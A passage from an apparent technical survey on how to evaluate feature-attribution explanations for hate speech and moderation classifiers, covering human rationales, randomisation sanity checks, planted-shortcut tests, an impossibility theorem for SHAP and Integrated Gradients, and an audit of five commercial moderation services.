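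A platform that plans ahead can do better by training the classifier to handle deletions before using it. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) adds a second copy of every training text with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This made models much more robust to such inputs. The score of a fragment can then be read, roughly, as how likely a post containing those words is to break the rule. Unlike with ROAR, the platform can test the same classifier it uses to moderate posts. But this doesn't help anyone auditing a classifier that is already running.

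### What human rationales can check

Studies that compare hate speech highlights with human rationales usually rely on *HateXplain* (2020). Mathew, Saha and colleagues built this dataset from 20,148 posts on Twitter and Gab, a social network, which they found by searching for words on lists of hateful and offensive terms. They tried out 621 crowd workers and kept 253. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and each post took the majority label.

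If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers then marked the words that could justify the label. They marked about 5.5 words per post, out of an average of 23. Mathew and colleagues tried to get the original labellers to do the marking but could not always manage it, so some rationales give one person's reasons for a label that other people chose.

The workers marked the words they thought justified the label, not the words a classifier used, so agreement with them measures only plausibility. Agreement is also easy to achieve, because the three most common content words in the rationales for hate speech appear in 30% of the hateful posts. A program that highlighted terms from a list of slurs could probably match many of the rationales without using the classifier.

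HateXplain has no human rationales for normal posts, so there is nothing to compare a highlight with when a classifier flags a harmless post. Those are the cases where highlights are most useful for moderation.

The labels are uncertain too. In a study by Eilertsen and colleagues, the classifier disagreed with the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the HateXplain labels questionable, or 17% of the whole test set. These included "normal" labels on posts with derogatory language about a group. The researchers did not review the posts on which the classifier and the label agreed.

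Mathew and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness, by deleting the five highest-ranked words, and found that a highlight can score high on plausibility but low on comprehensiveness. When they trained an older type of network to place its attention on the words that people had marked, its overlap with the human rationales rose from 0.369 to 0.506, the highest of ten combinations of classifier and highlighting method. Its comprehensiveness rose only from 0.278 to 0.281, the second lowest of the ten. For BERT with LIME highlights, similar training raised comprehensiveness from 0.436 to 0.500 but slightly reduced the overlap, from 0.468 to 0.452.

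The same split appears outside hate speech. Across the seven datasets in ERASER, attention matched the human rationales best on five, while LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six.

### When annotators mark different words

A comparison with a single human rationale also assumes that people agree on one, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that they often don't. In HateXplain, the overlap between different annotators' marks averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical marks. Agreement was higher in a Brazilian dataset of 7,000 Instagram comments about politicians, where the overlap between two experts averaged 0.67.

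One HateXplain post attacks people who support illegal immigration and calls them idiots. Two annotators labelled it hate speech and marked words like "illegal", "immigration" and "islamic", but not "idiot". The third labelled it merely offensive and marked "idiot". Each annotator's marks make sense given the label they chose, so a highlight that perfectly matched the third annotator's marks would look partly wrong to the other two.

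When annotators mark different words, the usual solution is to keep only the words that most of them marked, which discards their disagreement. Muscato and colleagues also trained classifiers on soft rationales, which give a word more weight the more annotators marked it. They conclude that the soft versions generally do better, which seems fair for agreement with annotators but is less clear for faithfulness. On HateXplain, the configuration that scored highest on both ordinary and soft comprehensiveness had learned from the majority's marks. They trained each configuration with a single random seed, so small differences may be noise.

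Their most useful result for an auditor is that the ordinary and soft versions of the same measure agreed poorly. Across about ten configurations, ordinary and soft comprehensiveness had a correlation of 0.41 on HateXplain and 0.01 on the Brazilian data. For sufficiency, the correlations were −0.46 and −0.21, so classifiers that looked better on one version tended to look worse on the other. Ten configurations are too few to estimate correlations precisely, but the two versions should agree much better than this if both are good guides to faithfulness.

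In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) treated disagreement between annotators as a problem to remove. They collected word-level rationales for about 6,000 Hindi, 4,500 Telugu and 6,300 English posts, which is valuable because hardly any such data existed for Hindi or Telugu. Agreement started at 61 to 80%. After extra guidance sessions and another round of marking, it reached 81 to 85 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. People can evidently learn to mark the same words, but a highlight that matches those words then reflects the guidance as well as the annotators' own judgement.

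The number of deleted words also matters. Rehman and colleagues measure comprehensiveness by replacing the top five words with mask tokens. The Telugu comments average only 6.5 words, so this masks most of a typical comment, and almost any highlight would look comprehensive.

### Which methods do well on hate speech

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of attribution methods on hate speech in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*. They trained BERT classifiers on 4,000 English and 5,000 Italian tweets and tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion, a form of occlusion that also varies the words around the one it removes. They also looked at attention weights.

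The English classifier labelled "You are a smart woman" misogynous. Deleting "woman" lowered the probability by 0.476, far more than deleting any other word. Each method's scores for the sentence were scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1. SHAP gave "woman" 0.78 and Sampling-and-Occlusion gave it 0.52. Plain gradients gave it 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 for "smart". Integrated Gradients gave it −0.20, which would mean the word made the sentence look less misogynous. Attention varied so much between layers and heads that it showed no clear pattern. Attanasio and colleagues recommend only SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion.

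The two winning methods do less well on some of Attanasio and colleagues' other examples. In an abusive English tweet with several slurs, Sampling-and-Occlusion gave one slur a score of 0.29 and another 0.26. Deleting the first lowered the probability by 0.134, but deleting the second raised it slightly. They conclude that the mark on the second slur is unfaithful. It may be, but they deleted one word at a time, and this test fails when words can stand in for each other, as "gay" and "queer" do. Deleting both slurs together would have been more informative.

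An Italian example has the opposite problem. It opens with a two-word curse that literally insults a woman but in practice just expresses surprise, and the classifier wrongly judged the whole sentence harmless. Deleting the first word of the curse raised the predicted probability of misogyny by 0.947, and deleting the second raised it by 0.797. SHAP gave the first word −0.69 but the second only −0.01, so a reader of the highlight would conclude that the second word didn't matter. The second word is a slur by itself, so it probably counts towards misogyny when it stands alone and against it as part of the curse, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

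All of this evidence comes from a handful of sentences. Attanasio and colleagues wrote some of them and also judged which highlights were plausible. The comparison is useful for showing how particular highlights fail, but it is weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods.

In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) report averages instead and get a very different ranking. They used HateXplain and about 6,400 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. They deleted the words each method marked and measured the drop in the classifier's confidence, the same idea as comprehensiveness. They marked words in two ways, taking either a fixed number of top words or every word above a cut-off score.

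| Method | English, fixed number | English, cut-off | Hinglish, fixed number | Hinglish, cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Integrated Gradients, which looked useless in the 2022 examples, had the largest drop in three of the four columns. In the fourth, gradient times input had a larger drop than Integrated Gradients, 0.68 to 0.41. Different methods again scored best on plausibility. Attention matched the human rationales best in English, and LIME matched them best in Hinglish.

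Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the four methods, and during training they pushed that method's highlights towards the human rationales. The 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and the 0.25 for LIME therefore come from different classifiers. Some of the gap may reflect how heavily each classifier came to rely on a few words.

The number of deleted words may differ too. On Hinglish, the drop for Integrated Gradients doubled from 0.41 to 0.82 when the cut-off replaced the fixed number, perhaps because more words passed the cut-off. Even with fixed numbers, Qureshi and colleagues let LIME mark at most 10 words but the other methods up to 25, which is more than the average HateXplain post contains. They also gave LIME only 128 altered copies of each post, far below its default, which would make its ranking noisier. Deleting the same number of random words would have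 shown how much of each drop came simply from removing that much text.

### Why the rankings conflict

Much of the conflict between the two studies arises because they used different classifiers and posts, and because one deleted single words while the other deleted many at once. But the rankings could conflict even on the same classifier and posts, because the measures are biased towards certain methods.

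*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some measures work almost the same way as the methods they test. The clearest example is occlusion, which deletes one word at a time. If a test also deletes one word from each post, occlusion ranks first by definition, so the result is no independent evidence of whether its highlights are right. When a test deletes several words together, this advantage shrinks, and a method that considers combinations of words may score higher.

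Switching from ordinary to soft masking can also change how the methods rank. In Zhao and Aletras's experiment, DeepLIFT highlights beat random ones 56.1% of the time under soft comprehensiveness, the highest rate of any method. Under ordinary comprehensiveness, they beat random ones only 37.2% of the time, the second-lowest rate.

An auditor therefore can't choose a method by picking the winner of a published comparison. It makes more sense to test a few methods on the classifier being audited, using posts like the ones under dispute and deleting the same number of words for each method. If a method beats random highlights under several kinds of deletion, that is reasonable evidence that its top words matter to that classifier. If it beats them under only one, the result may be due more to the kind of deletion than to the words highlighted.

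### Highlights of uneven quality for men and women

Highlights can score well on average and still work better for one group than another. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gaps between male and female inputs. It tested six methods on five language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and a version of BERT that Meta had trained to reduce gender bias. The methods were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, versions of both multiplied by the input, LIME and SHAP.

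Seven measures assessed the quality of the highlights. Four were the ordinary and soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Two measured how much a highlight concentrates on a few words, and the last measured how much the highlight changes when the input changes slightly.

The models performed four tasks, none of which was content moderation. In two, they identified the gender in sentences such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". In the third, they decided whether a sentence expressed a gender stereotype, and in the fourth, they predicted reoffending from short descriptions of defendants.

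Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% had a statistically significant gap between male and female inputs. Chance alone would produce about 5%. In 54.8%, the gap was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which Dhaini and colleagues call considerable, though statisticians usually call an effect of that size small. Across methods, this share ranged from 49% for Integrated Gradients to 60% for its version multiplied by the input. The gaps did not always favour the same gender.

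Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the gender sentences, which treat men and women symmetrically. More than 80% of the results still had significant gaps, so biased training data can't be the only cause. They conclude that the explanation methods also contribute.

That conclusion is plausible, but the gap between male and female inputs could also come from their labels. In the gender task, the male and female versions of a sentence have different correct labels, as do the paired sentences about stereotypes, and a network can easily use different kinds of evidence for different labels. The reoffending data don't have this problem, but the men and women in them also differ in their criminal records and other details.

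A moderation version of the experiment could avoid both problems. An auditor could take harmless posts, swap one identity term for another, and compare the comprehensiveness of the highlights on posts that the classifier flags in both versions. If the highlights were less comprehensive when the posts mentioned Muslims than when they mentioned Christians, an audit that relied on them would be more likely to miss the reasons for false positives about Muslims. The classifier may score the two versions differently, so the auditor should divide the drop in score from deleting the highlighted words by the drop from blanking the whole post.

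Existing software can do much of this work. Dhaini and colleagues used ferret to produce the highlights and to compute ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but wrote their own code for the soft versions. EvalxNLP, a newer framework for benchmarking explanation methods on text classifiers, also computes scores for faithfulness, plausibility and complexity.

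## Tests with a known answer, and a proof of what highlights cannot show

Nobody knows for certain which words a classifier trained on real posts uses, so a deletion test can't compare a highlight with the correct one. Researchers can get around this by erasing what a network learned and checking whether its heat maps change, or by training a classifier to rely on a word they inserted and checking whether that word is highlighted.

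### Heat maps from a network that knows nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a heat map for a trained network, then replaced its learned weights with random numbers and mapped the same picture again. They replaced the weights layer by layer, from the output back, until no learned weights remained. A network with random weights hasn't learned to recognise birds or nudity, so if its map looks like the original, the original probably doesn't show what the trained network learned.

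In a second version of the test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. The network could memorise these labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both versions. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The sharper maps made by multiplying Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation also failed. Both kinds of map looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. On a photograph flagged for nudity, such a map could trace the outline of a body even if the classifier had learned nothing about nudity, and a moderator might well find it convincing.

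Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After randomisation, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attribution scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores changed, and when Adebayo and colleagues included the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the gradients are. A display that colours positive and negative scores differently is therefore safer than one that shows only their size.

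This problem seems to be much smaller for text. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the test on a BERT classifier for film reviews. The Integrated Gradients highlights became dissimilar to the originals as soon as they randomised the first layer. Their explanation is that a word's score adds up values across its embedding, so the influence of the input largely cancels out. The difference from images was clear, although they averaged over only ten texts.

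### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

A useless method can pass the randomisation test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a method that produced random specks would do extremely well, because two sets of random specks don't match. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be partly why they pass.

A good method can also appear to fail. If the lower layers of a network filter out the grass in a photograph, the upper layers cannot respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after someone randomises the upper layers. In networks like ResNet, some information also bypasses each layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels often stayed correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should have stayed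 similar too.

They also found that Guided Backpropagation, which failed in 2018, did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when they covered parts of the picture and measured the change in score. Their argument is a good defence of maps that change little when only a few layers are randomised, but a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when the whole network was randomised.

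Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of pictures instead. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network's map may correctly highlight it. They built a task in which each image placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In their example maps, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map marked both, for Guided Backpropagation as well as plain gradients. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

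Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong when only the upper layers are randomised or the picture contains a single object. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs, averaging over samples to reduce the effect of noise and avoiding biased similarity measures.

### The test in 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeats the test on 565 ImageNet photographs. The table shows how similar the maps made after randomising all the convolutional and linear layers of a VGG-16 network were to the originals. The middle column compares the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, and the last column compares the edges visible in the maps. In both columns, 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

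| Method | Ranking of pixels | Edges in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP had high edge scores because both divided the picture into superpixels before scoring anything. The outlines of the patches therefore come from the picture, not the network, so a patch that follows a person's arm is no evidence that the classifier recognised an arm.

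Whether a method passes a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a medical image classifier that produces its own heat maps. After randomisation, these maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a clear failure, but the hottest tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even when their hot spots are in different places.

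The result also depends on how many layers are randomised. On pictures of apple leaves, *FedXCrop* (2026) reports that after the top two blocks of the network were randomised, SmoothGrad maps still had a 0.81 correlation with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM. It concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. When the whole network was randomised, the correlations were much closer, at 0.26 for SmoothGrad and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. The effect that Binder and colleagues describe may explain some of the larger gap after partial randomisation.

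That effect is a less convincing defence of SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 barely changed SplitLRP's ranking of pixels, with a correlation of about 1.00. Those layers turn the network's features into scores for particular labels, so a map that hardly depends on them can't explain much about why the network chose one label over another.

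Since results vary so much between networks, a platform should run the test on the classifier it uses. An outsider with only query access can't run it, because the test requires changing the weights.

### Planting a word

A planted shortcut is a more demanding test, because the highlight has to mark specific tokens. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial tokens into copies of real texts and labelled each copy according to its tokens. They added these copies to the original training data, making it 20% larger, and trained classifiers on the mixture.

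They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one token decides the label by itself.
- Token in context: the token decides the label only if another particular token is also present.
- Ordered pair: two tokens are present, and their order decides the label.

The last two resemble an attack that combines a group's name with a hostile verb.

To check that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues tested them on new texts that each contained a shortcut. The classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label. The planted tokens are therefore the correct highlight for these texts.

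The three datasets were short sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table shows the results for the toxicity data. Each number is the share of planted tokens that a method ranked first for the single-token shortcut, or in the top two for the others. The LSTM is the older kind of network that Jain and Wallace studied.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
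|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, best baseline | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient was clearly best, scoring at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut and never below 0.87. Taking the mean of the same gradients instead gave much worse results. With the mean, a reader checking the single-token shortcut in the toxicity data would have had to go through 48 tokens on average to reach the planted one.

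For the LSTM, the ranking was almost reversed, with Integrated Gradients doing well and the L2 norm doing badly. A method that does well on single tokens can still do worse on combinations. LIME found all of the single-token shortcuts planted in the toxicity data, but only 59% of the tokens in BERT's context shortcut. LIME also did worse with fewer copies, finding the single token in only 67% of the comments for BERT when there were 100 copies instead of 3,000.

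It is surprising that plain gradients did well on BERT, because they did poorly in Attanasio and colleagues' misogyny detection examples. One likely reason is that a planted token completely decides the label, whereas a real classifier usually combines many weaker clues. The planted tokens also never occur in ordinary text. The L2 norm has no sign, but this doesn't matter when the task is to find one decisive token. Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

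A moderation team can run this test on its own model by planting an invented hashtag in a copy of the training data, retraining the classifier and seeing which methods find the hashtag. But a method that finds it may still miss a subtler reliance on the word "Muslim".

### Shortcuts nobody mentioned

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, an auditor often doesn't know which tokens to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted marks in training images so that the models verifiably relied on them, and asked whether explanations would reveal the marks to a user who didn't know about them. They tested heat maps, concept-based explanations, and explanations that rank training examples.

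None of these was effective at revealing unknown shortcuts. They did especially badly when the shortcut was not a visible object that a map can mark, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also suggested that models relied on a shortcut when they didn't. For text, a classifier's reaction to a dialect may be more like the blurred background than like a planted token.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models that have learned a shortcut with explanations from models that haven't. This is a sensible way to evaluate an explanation method, but an auditor of a commercial classifier rarely has a version without the shortcut to compare it with.

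### A theorem about SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions, a better version of the method would not fix the poor results seen in experiments. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

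Suppose a model's output is 0 when its only feature is 0 and 1 when the feature is 1. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Here are three models that fit:

*A*(*x*) = *x*

*B*(*x*) = min(3*x*, 2 − *x*)

*C*(*x*) = min(2*x*, 1)

A complete method must give the feature a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in all three. But near *x* = 1, raising the feature slightly raises the output of *A*, lowers the output of *B* and doesn't affect *C*. Someone who sees only the score of 1 can't tell which of these will happen, because the score measures the total change in output between the baseline and the input, not how the output changes close to the input.

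The theorem makes this general. Take an input *x*, one of its features *j*, and a distance *δ*. Let *g*₀ and *g*₁ be two ways the output might behave as feature *j* moves within *δ* of its current value, such as rising and falling. Let *F*₀ be the set of models that behave like *g*₀ there, and *F*₁ the set that behave like *g*₁. A user looks at the attribution scores Φ(*f*) and follows some rule *h*, which gives the probability of answering "*g*₁". The rule's worst-case success rates are

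specificity = the lowest value of 1 − *h*(Φ(*f*)) over all *f* in *F*₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of *h*(Φ(*f*)) over all *f* in *F*₁

and the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 on both. If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model that rises, it is right at most 10% of the time for some models that fall. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. There is therefore always one model in *F*₀ and one in *F*₁ with the same score, and no rule based on the score can separate them.

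The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously within a neighbourhood of its current value, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside that neighbourhood. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption.

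### What the theorem leaves open

This worst-case result shows that a SHAP score guarantees nothing about these questions unless the user knows more about the model, but not that a particular score is misleading. For a linear model, the user can answer them from the scores. A plain gradient is also enough to answer them correctly if the change is small enough. The theorem doesn't cover LIME and occlusion, but that doesn't mean they are reliable. SHAP scores still have the properties that follow from their definition.

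The theorem doesn't apply directly to whether a word is present or absent, because that feature has only two values. Bilodeau and colleagues think their proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values. Integrated Gradients works with continuous embeddings, but edits to a post change those embeddings in discrete steps.

But the same problem arises with whole words. The table compares the invented classifier for "Gay and queer parents welcome" with a second one that gives the same scores to the full post and to the post with both terms masked.

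| Version of the post | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full post | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "gay" masked | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| "queer" masked | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Both masked | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| SHAP score of each term | 0.35 | 0.35 |

SHAP gives identical highlights for the two classifiers, but at a threshold of 0.5, masking "gay" would remove the flag only in the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues also checked whether real networks behave better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no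 method did much better than guessing on the images.

The image result is less serious than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and moderators don't need to know what one pixel does. None of the datasets contained text. Still, the results show that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in models people would train.

### Asking the classifier directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to decide exactly what the question is and then query the model until the answer is clear. They work this out for the question of whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* for each unit of change in the feature, and the user wants to detect a change in output of at least *ε* within a distance *δ*. With *n* random queries, their test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of

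1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

For *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five queries give a detection rate of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features, the paper's estimate is roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

For moderation, a typical question is "Would the classifier still flag this post without this word?" Answering it takes far fewer queries, because there is only one altered post to score. The auditor first needs to know the threshold for flagging and decide what "without" means, including which filler to use and whether to remove every occurrence of the word. Masking "gay" and rescoring the post would distinguish the two invented classifiers, although their SHAP highlights are identical.

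If the answer changes with the filler, the auditor should report that instead of picking one version. Random sampling is useful again when the auditor wants to know whether any reasonable rewording would clear the flag. If a fifth of the reasonable rewordings would clear it, ten random ones have an 89% chance of including at least one that does.

Testing combinations of words takes more queries. Ten suspect words have 1,023 combinations, which take about 17 minutes to test at one query a second. An auditor can use a highlight to choose which words to try first. A wrongly highlighted word does little harm, because the auditor will see that removing it doesn't change the score. The greater risk is that the highlight leaves out a word or cue that matters. An auditor who suspects a dialect bias should therefore also rewrite the post in standard spelling and score it again, even if the spelling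 isn't highlighted.

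## Using highlights to audit a classifier for bias

Error rates can show that a classifier treats some groups worse than others, but not why, so auditors use highlights to look for the cause. If a classifier wrongly flags many harmless posts about gay people, highlights might show whether the word "gay" or something else in those posts triggers the flags.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues looked for disparities and their causes in five commercial services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. Between March and August 2024, they sent these services more than five million queries. They compared error rates for eight groups, ran identity swaps, and computed SHAP scores for posts the services misclassified.

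Some of the disparities were very large. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 of those 200. But error rates are reliable only if the dataset's labels are, and they can also differ between groups because the posts about one group include more borderline cases. The identity swaps and the SHAP scores were meant to avoid these problems.

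### Lists of influential words

SHAP needs many queries per post, so Hartmann and colleagues applied it only to the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. Even then, Perspective and Microsoft's service needed two weeks of continuous requests. The procedure had four steps:

1. Split each misclassified post into tokens and compute a SHAP score for each token, hiding tokens behind BERT's mask token.
2. Group similar tokens, such as "woman", "women" and "female".
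3. Average the SHAP scores within each group.
4. Rank the groups separately for each service, each dataset and each kind of error.

The table shows the five highest-ranked entries for ToxiGen.

| Service | Raised the scores of harmless statements | Lowered the scores of hateful statements |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | dumb, asshole, homosexuality, caucasian, rites | steel, waiting, brave, play, psychology |
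| Google | weapon, mormon, drunk, hindu, bullying | lucky, chapter, playing, character, openend |
| Microsoft | dumb, crap, child, breast, holy | ist, ple, unce, health, episode |
| OpenAI | gay, kill, chinese, muslim, christians | lucky, between, send, health, natural |
| Perspective | terrorist, a racial slur, queer, black, are | sau, lucky, define, protect, greatest |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services rely too heavily on identity terms. Google's longer list supports this, since 26 of its top 50 entries for false positives were identity terms. The lists also suggest that friendly words like "lucky" and "brave" help implicit hate get past the services.

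The lists are limited evidence of bias. They cover only misclassified posts, so they can't show whether "gay" gets an equally high score in harmless posts that the service lets through. ToxiGen consists of statements about social groups, so identity terms had many chances to rank near the top. Averaging also ignores how often a word occurs. One of OpenAI's top five entries for hateful posts it missed in HateXplain was "penguin", which probably reflects very few posts. Fragments like "ple" and "unce" come from the tokenizer and are meaningless to a reader.

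The SHAP scores are approximations. There were about 40,000 errors in total, judging by the sample that Hartmann and colleagues later read by hand, which was 5% of them. Even if SHAP had used all five million queries, it would have had only about 125 per post, while exact SHAP on an 18-word statement needs 262,144. The services may also have handled the mask token incorrectly. The general pattern for identity terms could hold despite this much noise, but the exact ranking of the words probably means little.

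### Sorting the errors by cause

A list of words doesn't show whether a slur was reclaimed or quoted, so two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives with their SHAP highlights and coded each error by its likely cause. They took most of the codes from earlier research on how hate speech classifiers fail.

The coders worked through the first 10% of the sample together, then coded another 10% separately and settled their disagreements. On a third 10%, also coded separately, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.61 for false positives and 0.59 for false negatives. If coders would match on 15% of posts by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they matched on about 67%.

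That is decent agreement for a difficult task, but the calculation leaves out posts that one coder marked "unsure", which were presumably among the hardest. It also rests on roughly 90 false positives and 110 false negatives. The coders then split the remaining 70% between them, so most of the results depend on a single coder's judgement of each post.

The table gives the main codes for false positives, as percentages of each service's sample.

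| Code | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Slur used without hate | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Reply opposing hate | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Reclaimed language | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Dialect | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Hateful after all | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |
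| Unsure | 10 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 11 |

Neutral mentions were the most common code for Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, descriptions for Google, and slurs for Perspective. Each code is reported as a share of a service's own errors, so the shares don't show which service makes a given mistake most often. Neutral mentions made up 18% of Google's errors and 20% of Amazon's, but Google's share may represent more posts because Google wrongly flagged 76.8% of the harmless HateXplain posts and Amazon 44.2%.

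Implicit hate was the most common code for false negatives, at 19 to 28% depending on the service. Between 8 and 15% of false negatives referred to the target group by an unusual name that the service seemed not to recognise. Another 15 to 22% were coded as hateful comments that the service treated as neutral or descriptive. That code doesn't really identify a cause, because it mostly restates that the service missed the hate.

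### When the highlights guide the coding

The coders used the SHAP highlights to choose codes. If a harmless post was neutral and the highlight marked only the group's name as a reason for the flag, they coded it as a neutral mention. If a missed post had a high score on "not", they coded it as a problem with negation.

This makes the coding much less useful as a check on SHAP. Suppose a service flags a post because of its dialect, but SHAP wrongly attributes most of the score to "gay". The coders could then record the identity term as the cause, and the resulting percentages would seem to confirm the word lists, though the percentages and the lists came from the same faulty highlight. Agreement between the coders doesn't solve this, since a misleading highlight would lead both to the same wrong code.

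The problem is smaller for reclaimed slurs and replies opposing hate, because a coder can recognise those by reading the post. But these codes describe only what kind of post the service got wrong, not which words produced the score.

A better design would have the coders label each post before seeing its highlight and again afterwards. The auditor could also test each suspected cause by editing the post. If the classifier seems to have flagged a neutral mention of a group, the auditor could replace the group's name with a neutral noun and check whether the flag disappears. Testing one edit for each false positive would add only 928 queries to the audit's five million and take about 16 minutes at one query a second.

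### What the identity swaps found

The swap experiment doesn't depend on SHAP, so it is better evidence about identity terms. Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "muslims" with "christians". They swapped these in 25,738 template sentences and 9,190 HateXplain posts, and calculated

swap score = score with the dominant term − score with the marginalised term

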